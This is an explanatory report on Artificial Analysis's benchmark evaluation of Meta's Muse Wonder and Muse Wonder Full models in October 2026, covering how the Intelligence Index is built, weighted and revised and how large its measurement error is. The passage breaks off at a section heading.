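# Artificial Analysis's evaluation of Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

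## The two Muse Wonder models and what Artificial Analysis reported

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are large language models that Meta released on 12 October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models and publishes their scores, prices and speeds, called both a material jump over Meta's earlier models. It placed Muse Wonder Full above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Muse Wonder one point below it. It also reported results on cost and on hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact.

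A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. A token is a unit of text, roughly a word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and developers pay for model use by the token. Reasoning effort is a setting, such as high, xhigh or max, that controls how much a model computes before it answers. An agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps, running programs or using websites along the way, rather than giving a single reply. An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

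### Meta Superintelligence Labs and the Muse series

Until 2026 Meta's main models were called Llama and had open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run them. Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Its two variants, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 at release on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall score for a model. Meta then released no new model for a year. It reorganized its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model, Muse Spark, scored 52 in April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Muse Spark was also the first Meta model without open weights.

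The division was then nine months old. *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, found that Muse Spark led on some health benchmarks and some that mix text with images, but fell short in coding and agent work. Meta took the result as support for its redesigned architecture, on which it planned to build larger models.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, version 1.2 in August and version 1.3 on 2 September. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, described version 1.1 as part of an accelerating push under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. By version 1.3, Meta was no longer far behind. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), only Anthropic's models scored higher than the new version at its max setting. Muse Wonder was therefore a jump over "earlier models" that included one close to the top of the ranking six weeks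 before.

Muse Wonder is the larger model that Meta had been planning. In Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch announcement, the company says that it trained both new models at Prometheus, a data center with a power supply on the scale of a gigawatt, and that both rest on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3 did. (A base model is the model as it stands after its first, general training, before developers train it further for particular kinds of work.)

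### Access and purpose

The clearest difference between the two models is who can use them. Muse Wonder is available to developers through the Meta Model API and also runs in Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. Muse Wonder Full, the stronger model, was released only to Muse Code subscribers, so under the terms of 12 October, developers could not build their own products on Meta's best model.

Both models are for personal and professional agent work, and Meta considers two abilities central to it. Active Memory is the ability to carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieve them when they are relevant to a task. Active Focus is the ability to keep working toward a hard goal by trying another approach when the first one fails, asking for clarification where needed, and checking with the user before an important action. Meta's demonstrations include an insurance claim, a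 wedding seating chart, and a playable kitchen game that Muse Wonder builds from images. Coding also matters here because a long software project requires a model to keep track of requirements through many rounds of testing and revision. Meta trained both models on long-running tasks of this kind.

Meta also plans to put Muse Wonder into Muse, its consumer assistant, starting with paying subscribers, and to use it to develop specialized models for everyone else. Muse Wonder Full began as a tool for programmers with a subscription.

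Meta had split a release before, in September, when it made Muse Spark 1.3 generally available at xhigh effort and kept the max setting in a limited preview for partners. Artificial Analysis scored both settings but left max out of its cost comparisons because Meta had announced no price for it. The cost of Muse Wonder Full is similarly hard to compare. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens, while Muse Code subscribers pay for access to the tool, and there is no obvious way to convert a subscription fee into a cost per task.

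### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the company's home page, offers "independent analysis of AI" to people choosing a model and a supplier. Its charts start with intelligence, speed and cost per task. The company also offers customers a tool for building their own benchmarks. Between 14 September and 6 October 2026, it published twelve articles, nine of them about newly released models.

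People outside Artificial Analysis use its charts as a first look at a new model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek looked very good on the chart of Intelligence Index against cost per task, where it scored 50 at about three cents a task. But the model did disappointingly on his own informal test, drawing a pelican. Because a model can do well on the chart and still do poorly on a buyer's own task, a buyer has reason to check both.

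Most of the October findings come from the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis often revises the set of benchmarks. It announced version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 three days later. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53 in July but only 34 on the version in force in October, because the tests had changed while the model stayed the same. Muse Wonder's score of 52 in October therefore reflects progress by Meta, even though the first Muse Spark, an earlier and weaker model than 1.1, also scored 52 in April.

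### The October scores

The figures come from two sources. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026), published on Auton AI News the day after the launch, gives the scores of Muse Wonder Full and its main rivals. *Meta*, Artificial Analysis's running comparison of Meta's models, gives the scores of Muse Wonder and the Muse Spark series on version 4.3.2 of the Index as of late October.

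| Model (reasoning effort, where given) | Developer | Intelligence Index, October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 | Chen |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 | Chen |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | Chen |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | Inferred: one point above Muse Wonder |
| Muse Wonder (max) | Meta | 52 | Artificial Analysis |
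| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Meta | 48 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | Meta | 45 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | Meta | 40 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | Meta | 34 | Artificial Analysis |

The figures for Muse Wonder and the Muse Spark models come from Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests, but the 56 for Muse Wonder Full comes from a news report. That model is missing from Artificial Analysis' own comparison of Meta's models, probably because developers could not buy it through the API. Chen's ordering of the top models is consistent with what Artificial Analysis had published shortly before: Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on the Index on 22 September, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached second place six days later. The 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from the one-point gap.

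Muse Spark 1.3 appears twice because Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting as a separate entry. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. When Artificial Analysis first tested Muse Spark 1.3, the max setting produced 62% more reasoning than xhigh on one benchmark of office work and 28% more on a simulated banking job, but scored only one point higher on the version of the Index used at the time. Muse Wonder's 52 is its score at max, so a developer who runs it at a lower setting to save money should expect a somewhat lower score. The December edition of Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, which used a later version of the Index, gave Muse Wonder 44 at max and 41 at high, with costs of $6.95 and $4.56 a task.

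For October, the same running comparison lists $4.54 next to Muse Wonder's score and $1.60 next to that of Muse Spark 1.3 at max. The column has no label, but these appear to be costs per task. Neither figure matches the models' prices per token, and the $6.95 in the corresponding place in the December edition matches what Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives as the cost of one Intelligence Index task on Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder scored four points more than its predecessor and, if this reading is right, cost almost three times as much per task.

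### What the findings depend on

The 52 and the 56 are scores on the Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) calls a "composite measure" of what models can do. The choice of tests and how much each one counts can change a model's score substantially. On 27 October, two weeks after Meta's launch, Artificial Analysis replaced much of the Index with version 5, and Muse Wonder's score went from 52 to 44.

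Muse Wonder Full overtook Claude Fable 5.1, a recent leader of the Index, but scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time. Fable 5.1 had led at the start of September with 66 points on an earlier version of the Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). By 12 October, two newer models from Anthropic had already passed it.

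Muse Wonder scores four points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 at max and seven points higher than the same model at xhigh, the setting that Meta made generally available in September. Muse Wonder Full scores eight points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 at max and eleven points higher than it at xhigh. Whether the jump is "material" depends on which of these gaps is meant and how large a gap must be for a user to notice it.

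Artificial Analysis defines cost per task as the weighted average cost in dollars of one Intelligence Index task. A model with a low price per token can still have a high cost per task if it uses many tokens.

The hallucination rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The rate can therefore fall without any gain in the model's factual knowledge. This happened with Muse Spark 1.2 in August, when the rate fell from 38% to 28% while the share of correct answers fell from 41% to 38%. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the change to the model declining more often.

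Readers trust these figures in large part because they are described as "independent". Artificial Analysis is a separate company from Meta and runs the tests itself, but it also works with developers whose models it ranks. In April, it disclosed that Meta had given it early access to the first Muse Spark for benchmarking. It also supported Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1.

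## How the Intelligence Index turns many tests into one number

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs a model on a set of tests, puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the weight of that test and adds up the products:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Each s is the model's score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the Index runs from 0 to 100, and a test with a weight of 10% can add at most 10 points. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test with a 10% weight, so that test contributed 5.9 of the 53 points that Artificial Analysis gave Astra in early September.

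Muse Wonder's 52 is an average across tests that are scored in different ways, not the percentage of questions it got right. Some tests award partial credit, and others give none for a task that is almost finished. Two produce ratings like those of chess players, which Artificial Analysis must convert before averaging them with the other results.

### The tests in force on 12 October

Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 on 7 September and followed it with two smaller revisions. These changed how the company judges and rates office work but did not change the weights. Its version history dates the later revision, 4.3.2, from September to October, so Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full got their first scores on that version.

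| Category | Test | What the model does | Basis of the grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | Office tasks within long business projects | Yes-or-no checks, and comparison with other models' work | 15% |
| | GDPval-AA | Work tasks from 44 occupations | Comparison with other models' work | 10% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | Automatic check of the final state of the apps | 5% |
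| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs through a command line | Automatic tests | 10% |
| | SciCode | Python programs for scientific computing | Automatic tests | 10% |
| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | Match with a reference answer | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | The same questions | Avoidance of wrong answers | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | Checklist, with credit only for a perfect result | 10% |
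| | AA-LCR | Questions across about 100,000 tokens of documents | Match with a reference answer | 5% |
| Scientific reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 expert-level questions | Match with a reference answer | 10% |
| | CritPt | 70 research-level physics problems | The test authors' grading server | 10% |

The model works as an agent in four of these tests (AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0), which together make up 40% of the Index. It works without tools in the others.

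### From task to grade

AA-Briefcase has the largest weight of any test. It consists of 91 tasks in four simulated business projects: data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Artificial Analysis says in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) that specialists from firms such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing the tasks. A task may call for a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

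The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the project's files and has no internet connection. The four projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports, and some of the files contradict each other. The model reads the task, runs commands and code to search the files, and builds the document. It has up to 500 turns, where a turn is one message and any commands the model issues with it. It cannot ask questions, so it has to make assumptions and note them. It finishes by submitting its files or declaring the task impossible.

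The tasks in a project build on one another from week to week, but a model starts each task without its own earlier work. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis can supply standard versions of the earlier documents, the same for every model. This keeps an early mistake from ruining the rest of a project and makes the tasks comparable. It also means that Active Memory, one of the two abilities Meta considers central to Muse Wonder, does not affect the score.

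Grading combines two methods. In the first, a language model grades each submission against a rubric of yes-or-no checks on whether it follows the instructions, meets requirements hidden in the files, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. In the second, a language model compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie, once for quality of analysis and once for presentation.

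Artificial Analysis uses both methods to catch work that looks polished but is wrong. The comparisons also help when the rubric is too hard to separate models by itself. When the test came out in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, so a rule that credited only perfect work would have given every model a score close to zero.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses automatic tests instead of a judge. The model gets a technical job in a field such as software, security, machine learning or hardware, and does it by typing commands and reading the output, for up to 500 steps. The job's own set of tests then runs on the result in a separate environment that the model cannot access. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

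Artificial Analysis runs all 66 jobs three times, which makes 198 attempts. Astra's 59.1% corresponds to 117 passes. One more pass would have added half a percentage point to that result and 0.05 points to the Index.

CritPt is the hardest science test in the set in that its problems come from research-level physics and had never been published. In version 4.3.2, the model first works through a problem, then puts its result into a code template. The answer is a number, a formula or a Python function. CritPt's own server checks the answer, and if it is a function, the server runs it on several test inputs. A sound derivation with a wrong final answer earns no credit. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at each of the 70 problems.

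Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects, with questions from mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The model returns an explanation, a short answer and a confidence score. A grading model then decides whether the short answer means the same as the reference answer, allowing a small margin of error on numerical problems. The grader is instructed not to solve the problem itself.

### How a rating becomes a component

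The comparisons in AA-Briefcase produce wins, losses and ties, while the Index needs a number between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis gets there through Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the conventional scale, the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player who leads by 100 points has a 64% chance of winning, and one who leads by 400 points has a 91% chance.

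Artificial Analysis fits all the ratings together, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely, rather than updating them after each game as a chess federation does. Since version 4.3.2 it has used a method called Crowd-BT, which also accounts for how reliable each judge has been. A single win is weaker evidence that a model is stronger if the judge's verdicts are noisy.

The rubric does not produce matches, so the company creates synthetic ones: a program compares two models' rubric results and awards the win. It then combines the ratings for rubric, analysis and presentation into one. To fix the scale, it sets OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1000. The last step is a simple conversion:

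component = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, and a model would need a rating of 2500 for full marks. On the live leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which by then included models from November, Muse Wonder Full had a rating of 1729 and Muse Wonder 1659. These ratings convert to 0.61 and 0.58, which at a 15% weight add 9.2 and 8.7 points to the Index. If the ratings were similar in October, AA-Briefcase accounts for only about half a point of the four-point gap between the two Meta models, and the rest came from other tests.

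The October ratings may have differed a little, because leaderboard ratings change as new models join. For the Index, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating on the day it adds the model. Otherwise, another company's release could change Muse Wonder's Index score.

### Harnesses, repeats and judges

A language model only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, a program that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and stops the model at the turn limit. Artificial Analysis uses its own open-source harness, Stirrup, for AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, and another called mini-swe-agent for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each test uses the same harness for every model so that differences in score come from the models.

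Harnesses differ in ways that could affect results. In GDPval-AA, a model that has filled 70% of its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) summarizes its work and continues from the summary, whereas in Terminal-Bench 4.0 it always has the full transcript. Subscribers use Muse Wonder Full through another harness, Muse Code, and the Index cannot show whether the model does better or worse there than in Stirrup.

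Repeated runs deal with a different problem. Models give varying answers to the same question, partly because the tester allows some randomness. By default, Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, where 0 would make them pick the likeliest next token every time. It then averages over all attempts:

pass@1 = number of correct attempts / number of attempts

This score estimates how likely a model is to succeed on a single try. A model that solves a problem in two of five attempts gets 0.4 for it.

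Small tests usually get more repeats. Models make three attempts at each of Terminal-Bench's 66 jobs and five at each of CritPt's 70 problems, but only one at each of AutomationBench-AA's 657 workflows. AA-Briefcase is an exception, with one attempt at each of its 91 tasks. The reason may be expense, since Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 a task when Artificial Analysis introduced the test. Repeats reduce the effect of chance in individual runs, but scores still depend partly on which jobs or problems a test happens to include.

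The graders are another source of variation. Tests worth 65% of version 4.3.2 rely on a language model's judgment, and only AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode and CritPt do not. Language models are a practical choice for open-ended tasks because the alternatives, according to a report on automatic graders by the research institute RAND, are simple metrics that are too naive or human grading that costs too much.

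GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, mostly by checking whether an answer matches a reference. Grading AA-Briefcase is more subjective because it includes choosing the better of two presentations. Artificial Analysis therefore draws each AA-Briefcase judge from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. The same judge always handles a given rubric check. The panel includes no Meta model, so any remaining bias of this kind would favor Meta's competitors.

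Changing the grader alone can change a model's score. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and adopted a corrected version of a banking test. Most models' scores moved by less than a point. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the largest increase of any model, although Meta had not changed it. Because both updates happened at once, the gain cannot be attributed to the graders alone.

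### From version 4.2 to version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) had planned a single large update and had held changes back to keep the Index stable through several major launches. In September it decided that models were improving too fast to wait, so it introduced parts of version 5 early.

| Version | Date (2026) | Added | Removed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Corrected answers in AA-LCR; more running time for SciCode programs |
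| 4.3 | 7 September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Better handling of images in GDP.pdf |
| 4.3.1 | September | None | None | Newer judges for comparisons of office work |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | None | None | New method of fitting Elo ratings |
| 5 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt | New question set for AA-Omniscience; GDP.pdf cut from 10% to 5% |

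Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated them. Its other stated aims were to bring the tests closer to real work and to rely more on private test sets, which developers cannot train on.

Version 5 gives its four categories equal weight, as Artificial Analysis set out in October:

| Category | Tests and weights |
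|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 hard subset 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%), HLE-Diamond 10% |

FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, contains 132 tasks in real open-source projects. A model has to make a change that the project's maintainers would accept, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from fields including the life sciences, physics and engineering. The model carries them out through a command line. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

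The revision changed more than the list of test names shows. Only four tests carried over unchanged, and they make up 35% of version 5. The share of agent work also rose from 40% to 70%, if CritPt counts as agent work now that models can write and run code to solve its problems.

The new CritPt shows how a test can become harder while each problem in it stays about the same. The authors had revised all 70 problems. Artificial Analysis then dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose a model can solve those 30 and half of the other 40. It scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset, with no change in its knowledge of physics. (In practice, the new code tool pushes scores the other way.)

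### Two models with the same total

Since the Index is an average, very different models can get the same score. The table shows this with two invented models and the category weights of version 4.3.2. Each category score is the weighted average of the model's scores on the tests in that category.

| Category | Weight | Model A: score | Model A: points | Model B: score | Model B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
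| Agents | 30% | 70 | 21 | 40 | 12 |
| Coding | 20% | 60 | 12 | 45 | 9 |
| General | 30% | 40 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Scientific reasoning | 20% | 35 | 7 | 65 | 13 |
| Index | 100% | | 52 | | 52 |

Model A is much better at office and coding work, and Model B is better at factual recall and scientific reasoning, but their totals alone make them look equally capable.

With equal weights of 25%, as in version 5, Model A would get 51.25 and Model B 52.5. Model B would move ahead even though the models and tests were the same.

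Models with the same index score can have different strengths. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, but Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.

### Whether the average measures intelligence

Psychologists have long combined many test results into one score for a person's general mental ability. They justify this by noting that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests have something in common. The name "Intelligence Index" makes most sense if language models show the same pattern.

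There is some evidence that the Index can roughly predict results on tests it does not contain. When AA-Briefcase came out in June, it was not yet part of the Index, and Artificial Analysis found that models with higher Index scores generally got higher ratings on it. The exceptions included two Chinese models, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2, which did better than their Index scores suggested, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which did worse.

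The results of version 5 are more mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Some of the differences were too large to be explained by the best models being nearly equal. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models also work through a command line, it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi's overall score was 46, twelve points below the leader, so a buyer who used the Index to choose a model for terminal work would have passed over the one that did best on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

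The weights are also open to dispute. Artificial Analysis has reasons for preferring realistic and difficult tests, but no measurement could establish that office projects deserve a weight of 15% and physics 10%. This matters slightly for Meta because version 5 halved the weight of GDP.pdf, the test on which Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model, with perfect answers in 33% of attempts.

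A test's influence on the Index also depends on how far apart the scores are, not just on its official weight. AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25 percentage points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is worth 3.75 points on the Index. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis lists the same two models at 1796 and 1672. After the conversion, that gap of 124 rating points is worth 0.9 points on the Index, about a quarter as much.

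The scoring rules have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, where Artificial Analysis gives credit for each completed objective as long as the model breaks none of the task's safety rules. Astra completed every objective in only 41.6% of the workflows. If the Index used that stricter figure, the test would add 2.1 points to Astra's total instead of 3.4. GDP.pdf does use the stricter kind of figure, so the Index averages percentages that measure success by different standards.

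Artificial Analysis has also changed what the Index measures. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks and shifted from saturated knowledge tests toward business tasks. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the Index is poorly suited to tracking progress over the years. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

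Artificial Analysis writes that the Index "has limitations and may not apply directly to every use case", and describes it as primarily a test of text in English. The company tests speech, other languages and visual reasoning separately, although parts of the Index include images for models that accept them. The company is still confident that the Index is a more useful overall comparison of language models than any other existing metric.

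The Index can be useful even if models have no single underlying ability for it to measure. A buyer with dozens of models to choose from needs some way to shorten the list, and a broad average does this better than any single test. Muse Wonder's score of 52 supports the claim that it did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 over the Index's particular mix of work, but not that the two are equally good at any one part of it.

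Some users of the Index look at the separate results as well as the total. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, shows the official total alongside his own profile of each model across the four categories of version 5. Readers can also weight the separate results themselves. If a company wanted an agent for office work and programming and gave each of those categories half the weight, the invented Model A would score 65 and Model B 42.5.

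## What it means to overtake another model by a few points

In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and Muse Wonder scored 52. A model with a higher score is not always better. If Artificial Analysis ran the same tests again, every score would come out slightly different, and models with close scores could swap places. A lead is good evidence that one model is better only when it is larger than the amount the scores could change between runs.

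A ranking can also make a small difference look large. Muse Wonder scored 52 points in the October results that Chen reported, one point behind Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which tied at 53. One more point would have moved it from seventh place among the models Chen names to a tie for fourth.

### How large the measurement error is

Artificial Analysis does not treat every lead as a real difference. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5.1 at 1853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1824 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, but noted that the lead was "within the confidence interval", the range of values that fits the results after allowing for chance. On AA-Briefcase, it called the same two models "effectively tied" at 1694 and 1685.

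Those remarks concern single tests. A rough calculation shows how large the error on the whole Index might be. The methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes gives the number of tasks in each test and the number of attempts at each task. For a test with pass-or-fail results, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed and n is the number of attempts. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this margin of the model's true success rate. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so the table uses that value to show the largest error the formula allows. It covers five tests that made up 45% of the October Index.

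| Test | Attempts | Largest margin on the test (percentage points) | Weight in October | Largest margin on the Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 × 3 = 198 | 7.0 | 10% | 0.70 |
| CritPt | 70 × 5 = 350 | 5.2 | 10% | 0.52 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 × 5 = 500 | 4.4 | 10% | 0.44 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 × 1 = 2,158 | 2.1 | 10% | 0.21 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 × 1 = 657 | 3.8 | 5% | 0.19 |

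Chance errors on different tests partly cancel out, so these five margins combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to about 1.0 point for one model's score. The margin for the difference between two models' scores is larger, about 1.4 points, because both scores vary.

The other tests would add a little to that figure, but the formula overstates the error because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A strong model solves some tasks on every attempt and fails others on every attempt, so its total varies less from run to run than the formula predicts.

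### The two October comparisons

Muse Wonder Full's three-point lead over Fable 5.1 is about twice the rough margin of 1.4 points, so random variation between runs probably does not explain it. Muse Wonder trails Fable 5.1 by one point, which is within the margin, so a second run could have put it level or ahead.

Artificial Analysis rounds Index scores to whole numbers, so a score of 56 could be anything from 55.5 to 56.5. Muse Wonder Full's lead was therefore between two and four points, and Muse Wonder's deficit was between zero and two. Even a two-point lead would slightly exceed the rough margin.

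A one-point difference can mean little, as Fable 5.1's scores at different effort settings show. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which uses the October version of the Index, Fable 5.1 scores 53 at both max and xhigh effort. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses version 5, it scores 49 at max and 50 at xhigh. Max effort uses more computation, which should normally help a model, so its lower score may well be chance.

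These margins reflect how much scores vary when the same tests are repeated. They don't account for the choice of tasks, so Muse Wonder Full could consistently lead on the October tests and still fall behind on different ones.

### Effort settings and Fable's fallback

Comparing two models' scores also means comparing the effort settings they ran at. Muse Wonder scored 52 at max effort. On the same version of the Index, Fable 5.1 scored 51 at high, 49 at medium and 47 at low, so Muse Wonder's score at max falls between Fable's scores at high and xhigh.

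Each developer defines its own "max" setting, so the label does not stand for a fixed amount of computation. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, the model produced 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, eleven times as many. Comparing models at max shows roughly the best that each can do, but one may use far more computation than another to reach its score.

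Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 put it ahead of every Fable 5.1 setting in October. However, Chen does not give Muse Wonder Full's effort setting, and effort can change a model's score by far more than that three-point lead. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which tied with Muse Wonder Full, scored 20 points apart at its low and max settings on version 4.3.

Fable 5.1's score also includes some answers from other models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, another model answers it, which is called fallback. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default setup, which sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. In September, these models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the Index.

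Testers have handled refusals and fallbacks in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable alone, from a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Through the API, a flagged request to Fable 5 produced no answer unless the tester turned on the fallback to another model, so a tester could use that model's answer or record a failure.

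Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of Index tasks and 9% of tasks in both Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. The 4% for Fable 5.1 is a share of tokens, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

The choice could decide the order of Muse Wonder and Fable 5.1. If the fallback models handled 4% of the October Index by weight and succeeded on half of it, counting those requests as failures would have lowered Fable 5.1's score by two points to 51, one point below Muse Wonder. If Fable 5.1 had answered the requests itself, its score would probably have changed very little, since Claude Opus 5 is nearly as strong and scored 51 on the same version. Muse Wonder Full would have stayed ahead in both cases.

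### Where the Muse models led and trailed

Four of the October tests carried over unchanged into version 5. Results from late October and November show how the two Muse Wonder models compare with their rivals on all of these tests except Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Test | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | 1659 | 1729 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1812; Claude Opus 5.5: 1796 |
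| GDP.pdf (perfect answers) | Not given | 33% | Best result of any model at the launch of version 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | About 68% | Not given | Gemini 4 Argon: 78%; GPT-6 Astra: about 68% |

Muse Wonder Full's clearest strength is work with long professional documents. It scored 33% on GDP.pdf, a strict test in which an answer must meet every criterion. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would answer only about a third of the tasks perfectly.

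Muse Wonder Full trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 83 rating points on AA-Briefcase, the test with the largest weight in October. Once Artificial Analysis converts the ratings, that gap is only 0.6 points on the Index, so the two models did almost equally well on this test.

Muse Wonder was level with GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, but so was Muse Ember, a much cheaper Meta model that Artificial Analysis tested in November. Muse Ember scored eight points lower than Muse Wonder on the Index, so Muse Wonder's advantage over it must come from other tests.

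These three tests made up 30% of the October Index. The results of the preceding model, Muse Spark 1.3, are a clue to how Muse Wonder did on the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists them test by test. Muse Spark 1.3 did well on AA-LCR, which asks questions across long documents, with 83%, and scored 59% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. It was weaker at physics, with 25% on CritPt, and at command-line work, with 33% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Muse Wonder is a larger model and may have different strengths and weaknesses, but if they are similar, the change to the Index would have put it at a disadvantage.

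### The order after the tests changed

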